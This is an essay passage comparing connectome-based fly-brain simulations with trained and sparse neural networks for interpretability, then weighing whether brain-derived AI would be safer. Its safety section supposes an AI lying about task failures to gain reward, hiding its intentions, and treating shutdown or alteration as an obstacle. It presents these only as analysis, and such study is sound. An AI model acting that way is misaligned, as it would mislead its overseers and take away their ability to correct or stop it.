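But connectome simulation is competing with deep learning, which is improving quickly. During a five-year project to image a mouse brain, METR's time horizon would double almost 17 times at the current rate. Nobody knows whether the trend will continue that long, but AI now helps sustain it. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* (2026), METR found in a separate study that Anthropic's models had been improving about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and attributed most of the increase to AI.

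Faster AI progress would also help connectomics. Better tracing networks could shorten proofreading and perhaps infer the missing values, though people would still have to build the microscopes and slice the brain. Capable AI therefore seems more likely to help produce a large brain emulation than to result from one.

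## Is a connectome simulation easier to interpret than a trained network?

A connectome simulation could be useful without being very capable if people understood it better than they understand a language model. Nobody designed the algorithm that a trained network follows, so researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work it out from the network's internal parts. A simulated fly brain seems to give them a head start, because its neurons have names and biologists have studied some of them for decades.

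How much that helps depends on what "interpret" means. It could mean that researchers can observe every part, that the parts have stable meanings, that interventions have predictable effects, or that a short explanation predicts new behaviour. A network can meet one of these criteria without meeting the others.

### Can researchers observe every part?

Anyone who has the files for a language model or a simulated fly brain can read every weight, record every unit while it runs, switch off any unit and repeat the run. Neuroscientists can't do this with a living brain, so a simulation looks transparent to them, but it has no advantage over other software in this respect.

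Complete access to a system also does little to guarantee that we understand it. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied neuroscientists' methods to the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I. A group called Visual6502 had photographed a nearly identical chip and traced the connections of all 3,510 transistors. The resulting simulation was accurate enough to run old video games, so Jonas and Kording had a perfect connectome whose units they fully understood, which neuroscientists don't have for any brain.

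They removed each transistor in turn and checked whether three games would still start. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Removing any one of the remaining 385 stopped one or two games. These transistors do small general jobs, such as helping to add two numbers, but some could be mistaken for "Donkey Kong transistors" because of which games they stopped. Other methods were just as misleading. The activity of a few transistors closely followed the brightness of the last pixel shown on the screen, though they had no direct role in setting it. None of the methods produced the explanation an engineer would give, which would describe registers that store numbers, a unit that does arithmetic, and the steps by which an instruction controls them.

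The microprocessor analogy slightly understates how easy a fly's brain is to interpret. A microprocessor sends nearly every task through the same few parts, whereas a fly has taste cells for sugar and motor neurons for the proboscis, so the effect of removing one of these cell types is easier to interpret. A language model uses the same layers for poetry and arithmetic, which arguably makes it more like the microprocessor.

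### Do the parts have stable meanings?

Most neurons in a language model are polysemantic, meaning they respond to many unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so each neuron helps represent several. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, produced this effect deliberately. They trained a small language model whose neurons mostly had one meaning each, then trained an ordinary dense layer to imitate one of its layers. Each neuron in the dense layer mixed about 150 of the original neurons.

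Researchers often try to undo the mixing with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the first one's activity as a combination of a few items from a large dictionary. They hope each item has one meaning. Korznikov and colleagues tested how well this works in a case where they knew what the items should be. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the autoencoder's items scored 0.47 on average. A transcoder, which learns to imitate a layer's response to its input, scored 0.71. Raw neurons may also be more useful than researchers thought. Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a language model's own neurons work as well as an autoencoder's items for describing its circuits with few units.

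A fly neuron is easier to begin interpreting than a unit in a trained network, because its position in the body limits what its activity can represent. A neuron connected directly to sugar receptors, for example, probably has something to do with sugar. *Retinal processing of natural scenes* (2025) argues that assigning each part of a model to a cell type makes it possible to interpret the model mechanistically, and that this is hard with a model that only fits the data.

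The best evidence comes from Seung, who predicted what visual neurons do from their wiring alone. Physiologists had recorded fewer than a fifth of the about 200 cell types confined to the fly's optic lobe. Seung also worked out how the three Dm3 types, the predicted line detectors, fit into a larger circuit. Each Dm3 type probably inhibits the other two. Each also inhibits mainly one of the three TmY types, the one that prefers lines roughly perpendicular to those the Dm3 type prefers. A horizontal line would then suppress the cells that detect vertical lines, which would make both the horizontal and vertical detectors more selective. TmY cells of the same type excite each other, which might help a fly see a faint or broken line as continuous.

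A cell type called LC15, which carries signals to the central brain, receives input from all three TmY types, so it should respond to lines in any direction. Physiologists' recordings had already shown that it does. Another cell type, LC10e, receives input from two of the TmY types. If it needs both inputs to fire, it could detect corners, but if either one is enough, it would respond to lines in two directions. The wiring alone doesn't show which is true because it doesn't include the neuron's threshold.

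Seung made these predictions without running a simulation, and doubted that one would have improved them while so many of its parameters were unknown. His predictions support using the connectome to interpret neurons, but not simulating it. A well-labelled map can suggest what a neuron does, but a simulation adds thousands of guessed values, which may make the result harder to interpret.

### Do the labels survive training?

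A biological label describes a neuron in a fly, and it may not describe what that neuron does in a model whose weights or neuron properties were trained. Dhawan measured how often this happens in Lappalainen and colleagues' motion models. Each of the 50 models has eight subtypes of T4 and T5, which gives 400 preferred directions. Only 190 were within 45 degrees of the direction in real flies. Random directions would have given about 100, because 45 degrees on either side covers a quarter of a circle.

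A researcher who assumed that "T4c" in one of these models detected upward motion would therefore often be wrong. The labels were more reliable in the ten models with the lowest recorded error, where 51 of 80 directions matched when Dhawan tested the models with moving edges.

Neuron labels mean even less when training changes more of the network. Cho and colleagues let training set the sign of every connection, so a neuron that inhibits its partners in a fly might excite them in the network. Jin and colleagues' walking controller, FlyGM, learned new properties for every neuron. In the digital sphinx, the worm neurons received signals from the fly's body regardless of their labels.

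Shiu and colleagues' untrained simulation avoids this problem because its labels still correspond to the measured wiring. But it can do only what the fly's wiring and the modellers' assumptions produce. If it were trained to do something useful for people, its labels might lose their meaning.

### Do interventions have predictable effects?

Researchers can always find out what silencing a neuron does in a simulation by silencing it and running the program, even if they don't understand the network. The harder test is to predict the effect beforehand from an explanation of how the network works.

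Researchers can also compare a connectome simulation with the living animal. Shiu and colleagues silenced neurons in their model and then checked some of the results in flies. This comparison is useful for biology, but it means that an explanation can fail in two ways. It can be wrong about the simulation, or it can describe the simulation correctly when the simulation itself is wrong about the fly. A language model has no equivalent comparison, because researchers experiment on the same network they want to understand.

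Pospisil and colleagues' plan to activate fly neurons at random with light would replace guesses about the fly with measurements. The result would be an "effectome", a table of how strongly each neuron affects each other neuron. Recording activity alone isn't enough to build one, because a third neuron may drive both members of a pair. Suppose a neuron $X$ fires 10 more spikes a second on average when a laser is activating it, and another neuron $Y$ fires 2 more. The effect of $X$ on $Y$ is then

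$$\frac{\text{change in } Y}{\text{change in } X} = \frac{2}{10} = 0.2.$$

A hidden third neuron's activity isn't correlated with the laser, so its influence averages out. The method, which statisticians call instrumental variables, works only if the laser affects $Y$ solely through $X$.

Measuring every pair this way would take far too much data, so Pospisil and colleagues start from the connectome. They assume that a connection's effect is proportional to its signed synapse count and that unconnected neurons have almost no direct effect on each other. The recordings can override these assumptions. In simulated experiments, starting from the connectome reduced the error at least tenfold for the same amount of data.

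They also looked for the circuits worth measuring first. Their model of the brain is linear: the activity at each step is the connectome matrix times the activity at the step before. Some patterns of activity, called eigenvectors, keep their shape when multiplied by the matrix. Take two neurons that inhibit each other with a strength of 0.5:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & -0.5 \\ -0.5 & 0 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix} = 0.5\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -0.5 \\ -0.5 & 0 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} = -0.5\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

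If the first neuron is more active than usual and the second less active, the difference between them halves at each step, but the first remains more active. If both are more active than usual, each pushes the other below its usual level at the next step. Any activity in the pair is a combination of these two patterns, and each pattern develops without affecting the other.

In the fly model, only about 50 of the 121,327 neurons, on average, made up 75% of each of the ten strongest patterns. These ten were also nearly independent of each other and of the remaining patterns. The strongest was a circuit of inhibitory neurons that seems suited to comparing motion seen by the two eyes, and other researchers had recently proposed the same circuit. Another consisted of neurons that all inhibit one another. In a simulation, the neuron with the strongest input silenced the others, which could help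 a fly attend to one place at a time.

This is encouraging for anyone who wants to understand a fly brain one circuit at a time, but a full explanation would still be long. The 1,000th pattern was about a tenth as strong as the first, so researchers couldn't ignore all but a few. Later patterns also involved more neurons, about 500 each up to the 100th and about 1,500 each after that. Listing the main neurons in the top 1,000 patterns would take roughly 1.4 million entries, many of them repeats. The analysis also gives every neuron its own random input and treats the brain as linear, although real effects change with the brain's state. In the worm, synapse counts predicted the strength of a neuron's effects poorly, so measuring those effects could change the list of patterns considerably.

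Dhawan tested how well attribution predicts the effects of interventions in a trained connectome model. Attribution, which is also common in work on language models, uses gradients to estimate the effect of removing each connection without rerunning the network every time. In ten of the motion models, Dhawan removed each of the 604 kinds of connection between cell types in turn and compared the measured effects with the estimates.

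The better of two attribution methods had a correlation of 0.87 with the measured effects when the estimate and the experiment removed connections in the same way. The correlation fell to 0.13 when the estimate assumed the missing signal would be zero but the experiment replaced it with a typical average. Even knowing the true effect of every single removal didn't reveal a simple circuit. A typical model needed the 320 most important kinds of connection, more than half the total, to respond correctly to at least six of eight test clips. So a network can still be hard to reduce to a few important parts when every part has a biological name.

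### Does a short explanation predict new behaviour?

The best short explanation from a connectome simulation is probably Pugliese and colleagues' three-neuron walking circuit. It correctly predicts what happens in the full simulation when researchers silence either excitatory neuron, but not when they silence the inhibitory one, because other neurons can take over its role.

Researchers have recently found comparable explanations in language models. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small models at OpenAI to predict Python code while forcing most of the weights to zero. After every update, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix, and they gradually kept fewer, until about one in 1,000 was left in the sparsest models. They then searched for the smallest circuit that could do each of 20 simple tasks by freezing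 as many parts of the network as possible at their average activity.

One task was to close a quotation with the same kind of mark that opened it. The whole circuit for this task has 12 parts and nine connections. In an early layer, one unit detects any quotation mark and another distinguishes double marks from single ones. Later, an attention head, which moves information from earlier words to later ones, uses the first unit to find the opening mark and copies the second unit's output to the end of the text.

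A circuit for closing lists provided a better test, because Gao and colleagues used it to predict mistakes. The model has to decide whether a list is inside another list, in which case it needs two closing brackets. It doesn't count the opening brackets. It averages a bracket signal over all the text so far and checks whether the average is high enough. In a simplified version, suppose that the model needs an average of more than 0.15. After ten symbols, two of them opening brackets, the average is

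$$\frac{2}{10} = 0.2,$$

and the model correctly adds two closing brackets. After 20 symbols the average is only 0.1, so it should treat a long nested list as a simple one. The real model made this mistake on long lists. It also made the opposite mistake when Gao and colleagues put an unmatched bracket in a comment before a simple list. The long-list error appeared in ordinary dense models of similar ability too, so an explanation from a sparse model predicted a flaw in models that nobody had made interpretable.

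Other explanations of this kind may be less reliable. Drori (2026), in *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the experiment on children's stories and found that sparse models usually had smaller circuits. But the search for circuits could also find them for a task the model had never learned. Drori looked for a circuit that would follow a man's name with "is" and a woman's with "when", which makes no sense in the sentences used. A circuit of about 30 parts did this correctly more than 95% of the time, while a sensible version of the task needed about ten parts.

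In another test, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two people in a sentence. Drori searched for circuits using only sentences about one man and one woman, so a circuit could succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second person. The full model can't have relied on that shortcut, because it was right 81% of the time when both people were of the same sex. Many of the circuits did rely on it, and they almost always failed on same-sex sentences. Drori attributes this to the search method, not sparse training.

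*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* reports a similar problem with a tool for tracing circuits in ordinary models. In a toy network with a known algorithm, the tool could replace a multi-step calculation with a sum of one-step calculations that gave the same answers.

The same error can occur in connectome research. Pugliese and colleagues also found their circuit by removing everything that wasn't needed for a rhythm. A circuit that can produce a rhythm alone isn't necessarily the one that produces it in the complete network, as the result for the inhibitory neuron suggests.

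### Is sparsity enough?

A fly connectome and OpenAI's sparsest models each contain roughly one in 1,000 of their possible connections. If sparsity makes a network easier to interpret, engineers could get that benefit by training sparse networks, without using a connectome. Several studies in 2026 tested parts of this idea.

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) studied what single weights do by removing a weight, recording which predictions changed, and having a language model write a short description of when that weight matters. They counted a description only if it also held on new text.

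Korznikov and colleagues made their model's activity sparse rather than its weights. Each layer has 8,192 neurons, but only the eight most active can send a signal at any moment. A language model described what each of 100 neurons responded to, then used the description to predict which new examples activated the neuron, a test on which guessing would be right half the time.

Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, removed 70% or 90% of the weights from a trained image-recognition network and retrained the rest. Zhang then looked for the smallest set of parts, or circuit, that could recognise each of 100 kinds of object. For a fair comparison, circuits from different networks had to reproduce their own network's decisions equally well.

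| Study | What is sparse | Measure | Sparse network | Dense network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Weights, during training | Relative size of circuits | 1 | About 16 |
| Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim | Weights, during training | Nonzero weights with a reliable description | 9.6% | 1.5% |
| Korznikov and colleagues | Activity, during training | Accuracy of neuron descriptions | 87% | 61% |
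| Zhang | Weights, after training | Share of parts in a circuit | 15.6–15.8% | 15.0% |

The first three studies compared sparse and dense networks matched in performance or design, and the sparse network was clearly easier to interpret in all three. Korznikov and colleagues also tested a dense network as wide as their sparse one. It scored 67%, so most of the improvement came from sparse activity, not from having more neurons.

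Zhang found that removing weights made the network's wiring divide more neatly into groups but also made the circuits slightly larger, so a sparse wiring diagram doesn't guarantee simple computation. Learning under the constraint seems to matter, because training can then put the network's few connections where they make a simple circuit.

This may put a connectome at a disadvantage. Training determined which connections Gao and colleagues' models kept, whereas evolution and development have already shaped a fly's wiring to suit the fly. A network that has to learn addition through that wiring may need to spread each number over many neurons that had no role in representing numbers. Nobody has tested this, and evolution might equally have produced wiring that keeps different functions separate.

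Sparse training also has serious limits. Even in the sparse models that Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim studied, at least 85% of the nonzero weights had no reliable short description. Gao and colleagues' models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as dense models of similar ability, and the researchers don't expect the method to produce a leading AI system. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 review, reports that keeping such models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights is still hard. MaleCNS, with 25.6 million edges, is already about that size.

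Researchers may be able to use small sparse models to study larger ones. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" that translate activity between the two. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to write the other type. Researchers can't easily use a fly connectome this way to study a language model, because a fly has no circuits for language tasks such as choosing a quotation mark.

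### A decisive experiment

No study has directly compared how well people can interpret a connectome network and a sparse trained network. Such a comparison would be practical because both exist at similar sizes. Steering a virtual fly would be a good test task because it is the most favorable to the connectome network.

Researchers would train several copies of four networks: one with the fly's wiring; one rewired so that each neuron keeps its number of connections; one with the same total number of connections, chosen by training; and one with dense connections. They would adjust the networks until all steered equally well. Otherwise a network might look simpler only because it had learned less.

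One AI system could then study each network with the same computing time and the same number of trial interventions, and write an explanation of at most 1,000 words. It would study the fly network twice, once with the names of the cell types and once with random codes in their place. The system has been trained on a lot of text about fly neurons, so the names might help it for reasons unrelated to the wiring.

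A separate system would see only the explanation and predict the effects of new interventions, such as silencing a group of neurons or changing a sensory signal in an unfamiliar situation. About half should have large effects, so that nobody could score well by predicting no change every time. Some interventions should silence several neurons together, because backup neurons can hide the importance of a single one. The comparisons would separate four possible advantages:

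| Comparison | What a difference would measure |
|---|---|
| Fly wiring with names, against the same wiring without names | The value of biological knowledge |
| Fly wiring without names, against rewired | The value of the fly's particular connections |
| Connections chosen by training, against rewired | The value of letting training choose |
| Connections chosen by training, against dense | The combined value of sparsity and letting training choose |

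On present evidence, the sparse trained network would probably be at least as easy to interpret as the fly network without neuron names. With names, the fly network might be the easier one, particularly if training left most neuron properties unchanged, but only for things that flies do. Biologists know what sugar cells are for and, after decades of work, what T4 cells are for. No fly neuron has a known role in writing code, so the names would explain almost nothing about how a connectome network trained to write code does it.

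## Would AI built this way be safer?

People could understand a network in detail and still find that it was pursuing something harmful, so an AI that is easier to interpret isn't necessarily safer. The claim that AI derived from brains would be safer needs four premises:

1. People can understand it.
2. Its motives will resemble those of an animal or a person.
3. The resemblance will make it trustworthy, or at least easy to correct.
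4. It will arrive early enough to affect how powerful AI turns out.

All four have to be true of the same system, and most versions of the argument have difficulty meeting that requirement. For example, named neurons make a fly simulation easier to understand, at least for things flies do, but resembling a fly would not be a reason to trust a powerful AI.

### What could AI safety take from brains?

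In *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024) set out the fullest programme for using the brain to make AI safer. They start from the observation that people are the only agents known to have general intelligence, and that people cope well with unfamiliar situations and can cooperate. They evaluate eight approaches to three problems: robustness (behaving sensibly when the input is unusual), specification (doing what people meant, even if they said it badly) and assurance (being able to check that a system works as intended).

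| Proposal | Aim | Needs a connectome? |
|---|---|---|
| Copy what makes animals' senses robust | Robustness | No |
| Train a virtual animal on brain recordings and behaviour | All three, by simulating a mind | Optional |
| Simulate a brain in biophysical detail | All three, by simulating a mind | Yes |
| Build AI from modules based on theories of human thought | Simulation, assurance | No |
| Adjust existing AI using brain data | Specification, robustness | No |
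| Train AI through stages that imitate evolution | Specification | No |
| Work out what the brain's reward functions are | Specification | No |
| Use neuroscience's methods to interpret AI | Assurance | No |

Copying robust senses is the most concrete of these. Changes to a photograph that a person would hardly notice can make a trained network mistake one object for another. Mineault and colleagues suggest building a model that responds to images as an animal's neurons do, working out what makes it hard to fool, and building that into AI. This could prevent accidents, but it wouldn't change an AI's goals, and it would also help an AI with harmful ones.

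The virtual animal, or embodied digital twin, is more ambitious. Researchers would train a network to predict an animal's next neural activity and movement from what came before, much as a language model predicts the next word, and then let the network control a virtual body. Mineault and colleagues expect considerable progress within a few years. They argue that this approach could help with safety because only a small share of possible intelligent systems would behave in ways people could live with, and matching brain recordings, a body and perhaps a connectome might rule out many of the others.

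Whether that works depends on which systems the constraints rule out. Suppose 1% of possible systems are safe, and a constraint eliminates 90% of the unsafe ones but only 10% of the safe ones. The safe share of what remains is

$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.9}{0.01 \times 0.9 + 0.99 \times 0.1} \approx 8.3\%.$$

If the constraint eliminated 90% of both, the share would stay at 1%. Nobody knows the real proportions, and Mineault and colleagues write that the premise needs careful examination. Results from models of the fly's motion pathway are discouraging. Lappalainen and colleagues' 50 models all had the same wiring and the same task, but some of their motion detectors responded most strongly to the wrong direction. If those constraints didn't determine the detectors' preferred direction, similar constraints could easily fail to determine an AI's motives.

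A biophysical simulation of a whole human brain would, in principle, reproduce human values along with everything else. Any failures might also resemble human ones, which people are used to handling. Cost is one obstacle. Mineault and colleagues estimate that mapping a human brain with electron microscopes would cost roughly $20–59 trillion, but they think newer methods using light microscopes might bring this below $1 billion in under ten years. These estimates differ by a factor of at least 20,000, so neither is much use for planning.

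Marblestone and Payne, two contributors to the roadmap, have since proposed a narrower target in *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*. They want to map the deep-brain circuits involved in reward, self-control and social behaviour, which existing partial brain maps leave out. They argue that training language models on people's ratings of their answers, as developers now partly do, shapes outward behaviour but seems to leave a model's internal drives and hidden goals untouched, and that real reward circuits could suggest better training signals. I find this the most convincing link between connectomics and safety, because it concerns motives directly and doesn't require a working emulation. But a wiring diagram wouldn't show what makes those circuits active, so researchers would also need recordings of their activity.

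### Where would its motives come from?

A fly has no human values to pass on. Shiu and colleagues' simulation responds to sugar and to touches on the antennae, and nothing in it represents people or what harms them. Other kinds of brain-derived AI would get their goals from other places:

| System | What it copies | Source of its goals |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained fly simulation | One fly's wiring | None beyond the fly's own responses |
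| Trained network with fly wiring | One fly's wiring | The training objective |
| AI with a brain-like learning algorithm | How a brain learns | A reward function that programmers write |
| Emulated person | One person's whole brain | That person |

Only the emulated person would have human motives by default. In the two middle cases, people would have to specify the goals, which is the problem developers of ordinary AI already face.

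Faithfully copied animal motives wouldn't be reassuring either. Evolution favours whatever helps an animal survive and reproduce, including deceiving, competing and resisting control. Female *Photuris* fireflies imitate the mating flashes of other species and eat the males that respond. The fruit fly's giant fibre helps it escape when something tries to catch it.

Mineault and colleagues acknowledge that humans wage war, favour their own groups and fall for manipulation. They therefore recommend copying only selected human features, such as robust perception and the ability to work out what others think and want.

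Copying only the parts of the brain that produce good behaviour is sensible, but it gives up the main attraction of emulation, which is that engineers could copy good motives without understanding them. To copy selectively, they would have to know which parts produce which behaviour. Good and bad traits may also share the same machinery. For example, working out what others think helps a person lie as much as it helps them cooperate.

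### Would an emulated person be trustworthy?

*Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), a roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, presented emulation as a formidable engineering problem that had a clear goal and might be solved by extending existing technology. It was mainly about feasibility, but others saw emulation as a route to safer AI, because an emulated person would have familiar values and people have long experience of judging one another.

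The usual plan is to emulate trusted researchers and run the emulations faster than real time, so that they can solve the safety problems of other AI. *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, a dialogue about one such proposal, suggests that an upload might have "a better alignment guarantee" than a language model. Foresight Institute's *Advancing Safe AI* reports that sixty experts discussed related ideas at a May 2024 workshop in Berkeley, which Sandberg co-chaired.

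Eon, the company behind the virtual fly, has made much stronger claims. Its *Upload the Human*, a home page text from March 2026 that may have been a draft, calls a digital human "aligned by definition" and uploading "the only credible path to aligned superintelligence". The slogan on Eon's *Brain emulation so humans can flourish in a world with superintelligence* is milder. Eon's technical account of its fly doesn't discuss safety or values.

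An AI is aligned if it has the motives its designers intended. An emulated person has the motives of the person who was copied, which could be good or bad, so calling it "aligned by definition" is wrong. The phrase also assumes a perfect copy. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* (2026) separates the rules by which neurons respond within milliseconds from those by which they change over hours and days. An emulation with only the first set could behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, but it couldn't form new memories.

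The slower rules are much harder to measure, and small errors in them could change someone's personality. Antidepressants alter emotional processing, and changing a single amino acid in one enzyme measurably affects how people think. An emulation with slightly wrong rules might resemble a person taking an unknown drug long-term. The essay concludes that uploading could simply produce someone "effectively drunk or insane". The hope that an emulation would have familiar values therefore depends heavily on learning rules, which a connectome doesn't contain.

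Even a perfect copy of a person would live in circumstances no human has faced. People are trustworthy partly because each has one body, depends on others and can go to prison. An emulation could run as many copies, think faster than its supervisors and perhaps edit itself. The more closely it resembled a human, the more likely it would be to object to being altered or switched off, which would make it harder to correct than an ordinary program.

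Supporters of emulation also have to explain what happens next. Salamon, in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Carl Shulman, warned that a world with emulations is not a stable resting point, though it might help people build safe AI. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly everything people can.) In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom made a related point. If emulation comes first, people have to survive both its arrival and the later arrival of other advanced AI. Suppose building AGI directly carries a 20% risk of catastrophe, and emulation carries a separate 5% risk. For the detour to be worthwhile, the later risk $p$ must satisfy

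$$0.95\,(1-p) > 0.80 \;\Rightarrow\; p < 15.8\%.$$

The emulations would have to reduce the later risk by about a fifth just to break even.

A faithful emulation might also have experiences, in which case editing it or switching it off could wrong it. Mineault is confident that today's virtual flies aren't conscious. Bradley and Saad (2025) argue that it would be extremely hard to avoid both dangerous AI and the mistreatment of AI that deserves moral concern.

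### What if the research gets only halfway?

Bostrom also warned that work towards emulation could first yield neuromorphic AI, which borrows some of the brain's mechanisms without copying any particular brain. Such an AI wouldn't inherit a person's values, and its makers might not understand it well enough to give it good ones. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that solving nearly all the problems of emulation would be great, but solving between 5% and 95% of them would be quite bad, because partial knowledge of the brain is enough to improve AI. Engineers have already done this with convolution, which needed only one idea from the visual cortex.

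Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, expects brain-like AI to arrive before anyone copies a brain. In *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering* (2023), he doubts that anyone can copy a brain without first working out how it operates, and someone who knew that could build brain-like AI straight away. He still defends mapping brains in *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective* (2023). He hopes researchers will decipher the cortex, the source of much human intelligence, later rather than sooner. But he expects connectomes to reveal more about the brain's reward system than about how the cortex learns, and so to help AI safety more than capability.

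This is plausible if, as Byrnes believes, the cortex uses roughly one learning algorithm throughout, while the reward system consists of many small groups of cells with different functions. A wiring diagram distinguishes groups of cells better than it reveals a learning rule. The harm from partial progress also looks small so far, because connectomes have contributed little to capable AI. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates that spending $100 million on emulation would bring AGI forward by only about a day.

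### A brain-like AI needs a reward function

Byrnes's main argument is that AI that learned the way the human brain does would have its own alignment problem. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, he describes the brain as a model-based reinforcement learning system. Such a system learns a model of the world, uses it to predict where different plans would lead, and favours plans with higher predicted reward. The cortex does most of the learning and starts with almost no knowledge. The rewards come from the hypothalamus and brainstem, evolved structures deep in the brain that make pain feel bad and make food feel good to a hungry person. Byrnes argues that compassion and a sense of justice also depend on these structures.

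If Byrnes is right, copying the learning algorithm would reproduce human ability without human kindness. Programmers would have to write the reward function themselves, and nobody knows what to put in it. Learning alone wouldn't supply good motives. Byrnes points out that MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, would act at random forever if its reward were always zero. Copying a fly's rewards wouldn't solve the problem, since a fly finds sugar rewarding and has no reason to care about people.

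A reasonable reward can still favor lying. Suppose an AI gets 10 points when its programmers think a task has succeeded and 8 for honestly reporting a failure. If it lies about a failure, there is a 10% chance that the programmers notice and give it nothing. Lying is worth $0.9 \times 10 = 9$ points on average, so it beats honesty. A penalty of more than 10 points for getting caught would fix this. But if the AI gets better at lying and the programmers catch it only 1% of the time, the penalty has to exceed 190 points.

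Researchers now deal with such problems by watching what an AI does, switching it off and changing the reward. Byrnes expects this to fail suddenly once an AI plans well enough to treat being switched off as an obstacle to avoid, for example by hiding its intentions. He thinks raising the AI carefully wouldn't be enough either, because a brain-like AI would keep learning after its release. He compares such an AI to a child who moves to a distant city and gradually drops the habits that only suited life at home.

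He also does not expect interpretability to solve the problem. Even if a brain-like AI were easier to interpret than a language model, researchers would have to check millions of learned items, many of them hard to put into words, and the items would keep changing. A company that kept pausing its AI to inspect it could lose to a less careful rival.

Parts of this picture are disputed. Many evolutionary psychologists think that the cortex has specialised innate abilities, and Zador's argument about the genome also gives evolution a larger role in wiring the brain. If they are right, copying the cortex might bring some social instincts with it. Byrnes also assumes that a cortex-like algorithm would be more powerful than language models, a view he repeats in *My AGI safety research* (2026). But his point about rewards doesn't depend on that assumption. It applies to anyone who copies how brains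 learn without copying what motivates them, and it strengthens the case for Marblestone and Payne's map. Byrnes recommends eight lines of research, including one on how human social instincts work and one on designing reward functions.

### Could it arrive in time?

At the present pace, human brain emulation is very unlikely to come before AGI. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* asks whether emulation could still help if AGI came first and then sped up the work. It estimates that the work would take at least six months, and more likely over a year, because cultured neurons need months to mature and researchers would want to test the whole process on mice before scanning a person. One emulation would then use about 20,000 AI chips at roughly $2 an hour each, or $40,000 an hour. Even if it ran at five times human speed, an hour of thought would cost $8,000, compared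 with about $200 for an hour of a senior professional's time.

Emulations would therefore matter mainly if governments had halted other AI development in the meantime. Suppose such a halt has a constant chance $h$ of collapsing each month, emulation takes $T = 12$ months, and earlier research has shortened that by $\Delta$ months. The chance that the saved time makes the difference is about

$$h\,\Delta\, e^{-hT},$$

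which is largest when $h = 1/T$. The author guesses that $100 million spent now would save 0.3 months, which gives $0.3/(2.718 \times 12)$, or 0.9%, at best. That guess is the weakest part of the calculation. If the money saved three months, the figure would be about 10%, but only in a world that had agreed to the halt.

Some people in the field have similar doubts. Max Schons, who helped write the 2025 report on the state of brain emulation, took up the subject mainly to reduce the risks of advanced AI. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons is now "less certain" that brain emulation would help, because AI is developing so fast, and puts more weight on its benefits to science and medicine.

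### Benefits for ordinary AI

Connectome research could make AI safer without producing any AI. Neuroscientists and interpretability researchers both try to explain large networks, and Mineault and colleagues want them to share methods. A fly simulation is a useful practice case because experiments have already established some of the answers. Researchers could remove the neurons' names, ask an automated tool to find the route from the sugar cells to the proboscis, and compare its answer with the known circuit. Dhawan's tests of attribution on the motion models took a similar approach.

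A tool that passed this test on a fly would be more credible when applied to a language model, though it might still fail there. Engineered systems can serve the same purpose, and their designs are completely known. Jonas and Kording, for example, used a microprocessor. The advantage of the fly is that its brain evolved, so its circuits may be messy in some of the ways that trained networks are.

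The most relevant safety test would be to infer a system's goals from its internal activity. Mineault and colleagues cite a 2019 proposal by Sarma and colleagues to study how values emerge in detailed simulations of worms, flies and zebrafish. A hungry fly and a well-fed one respond differently to the same sugar, so researchers could check whether a tool can detect the change in motive from simulated neural activity before the fly moves. Current simulations can't be used for this test because they largely lack hunger and other internal states, as Eon Systems acknowledges. Adding those states would be a modest project compared with emulating a person and could help researchers look for hidden goals in the AI that people already use.
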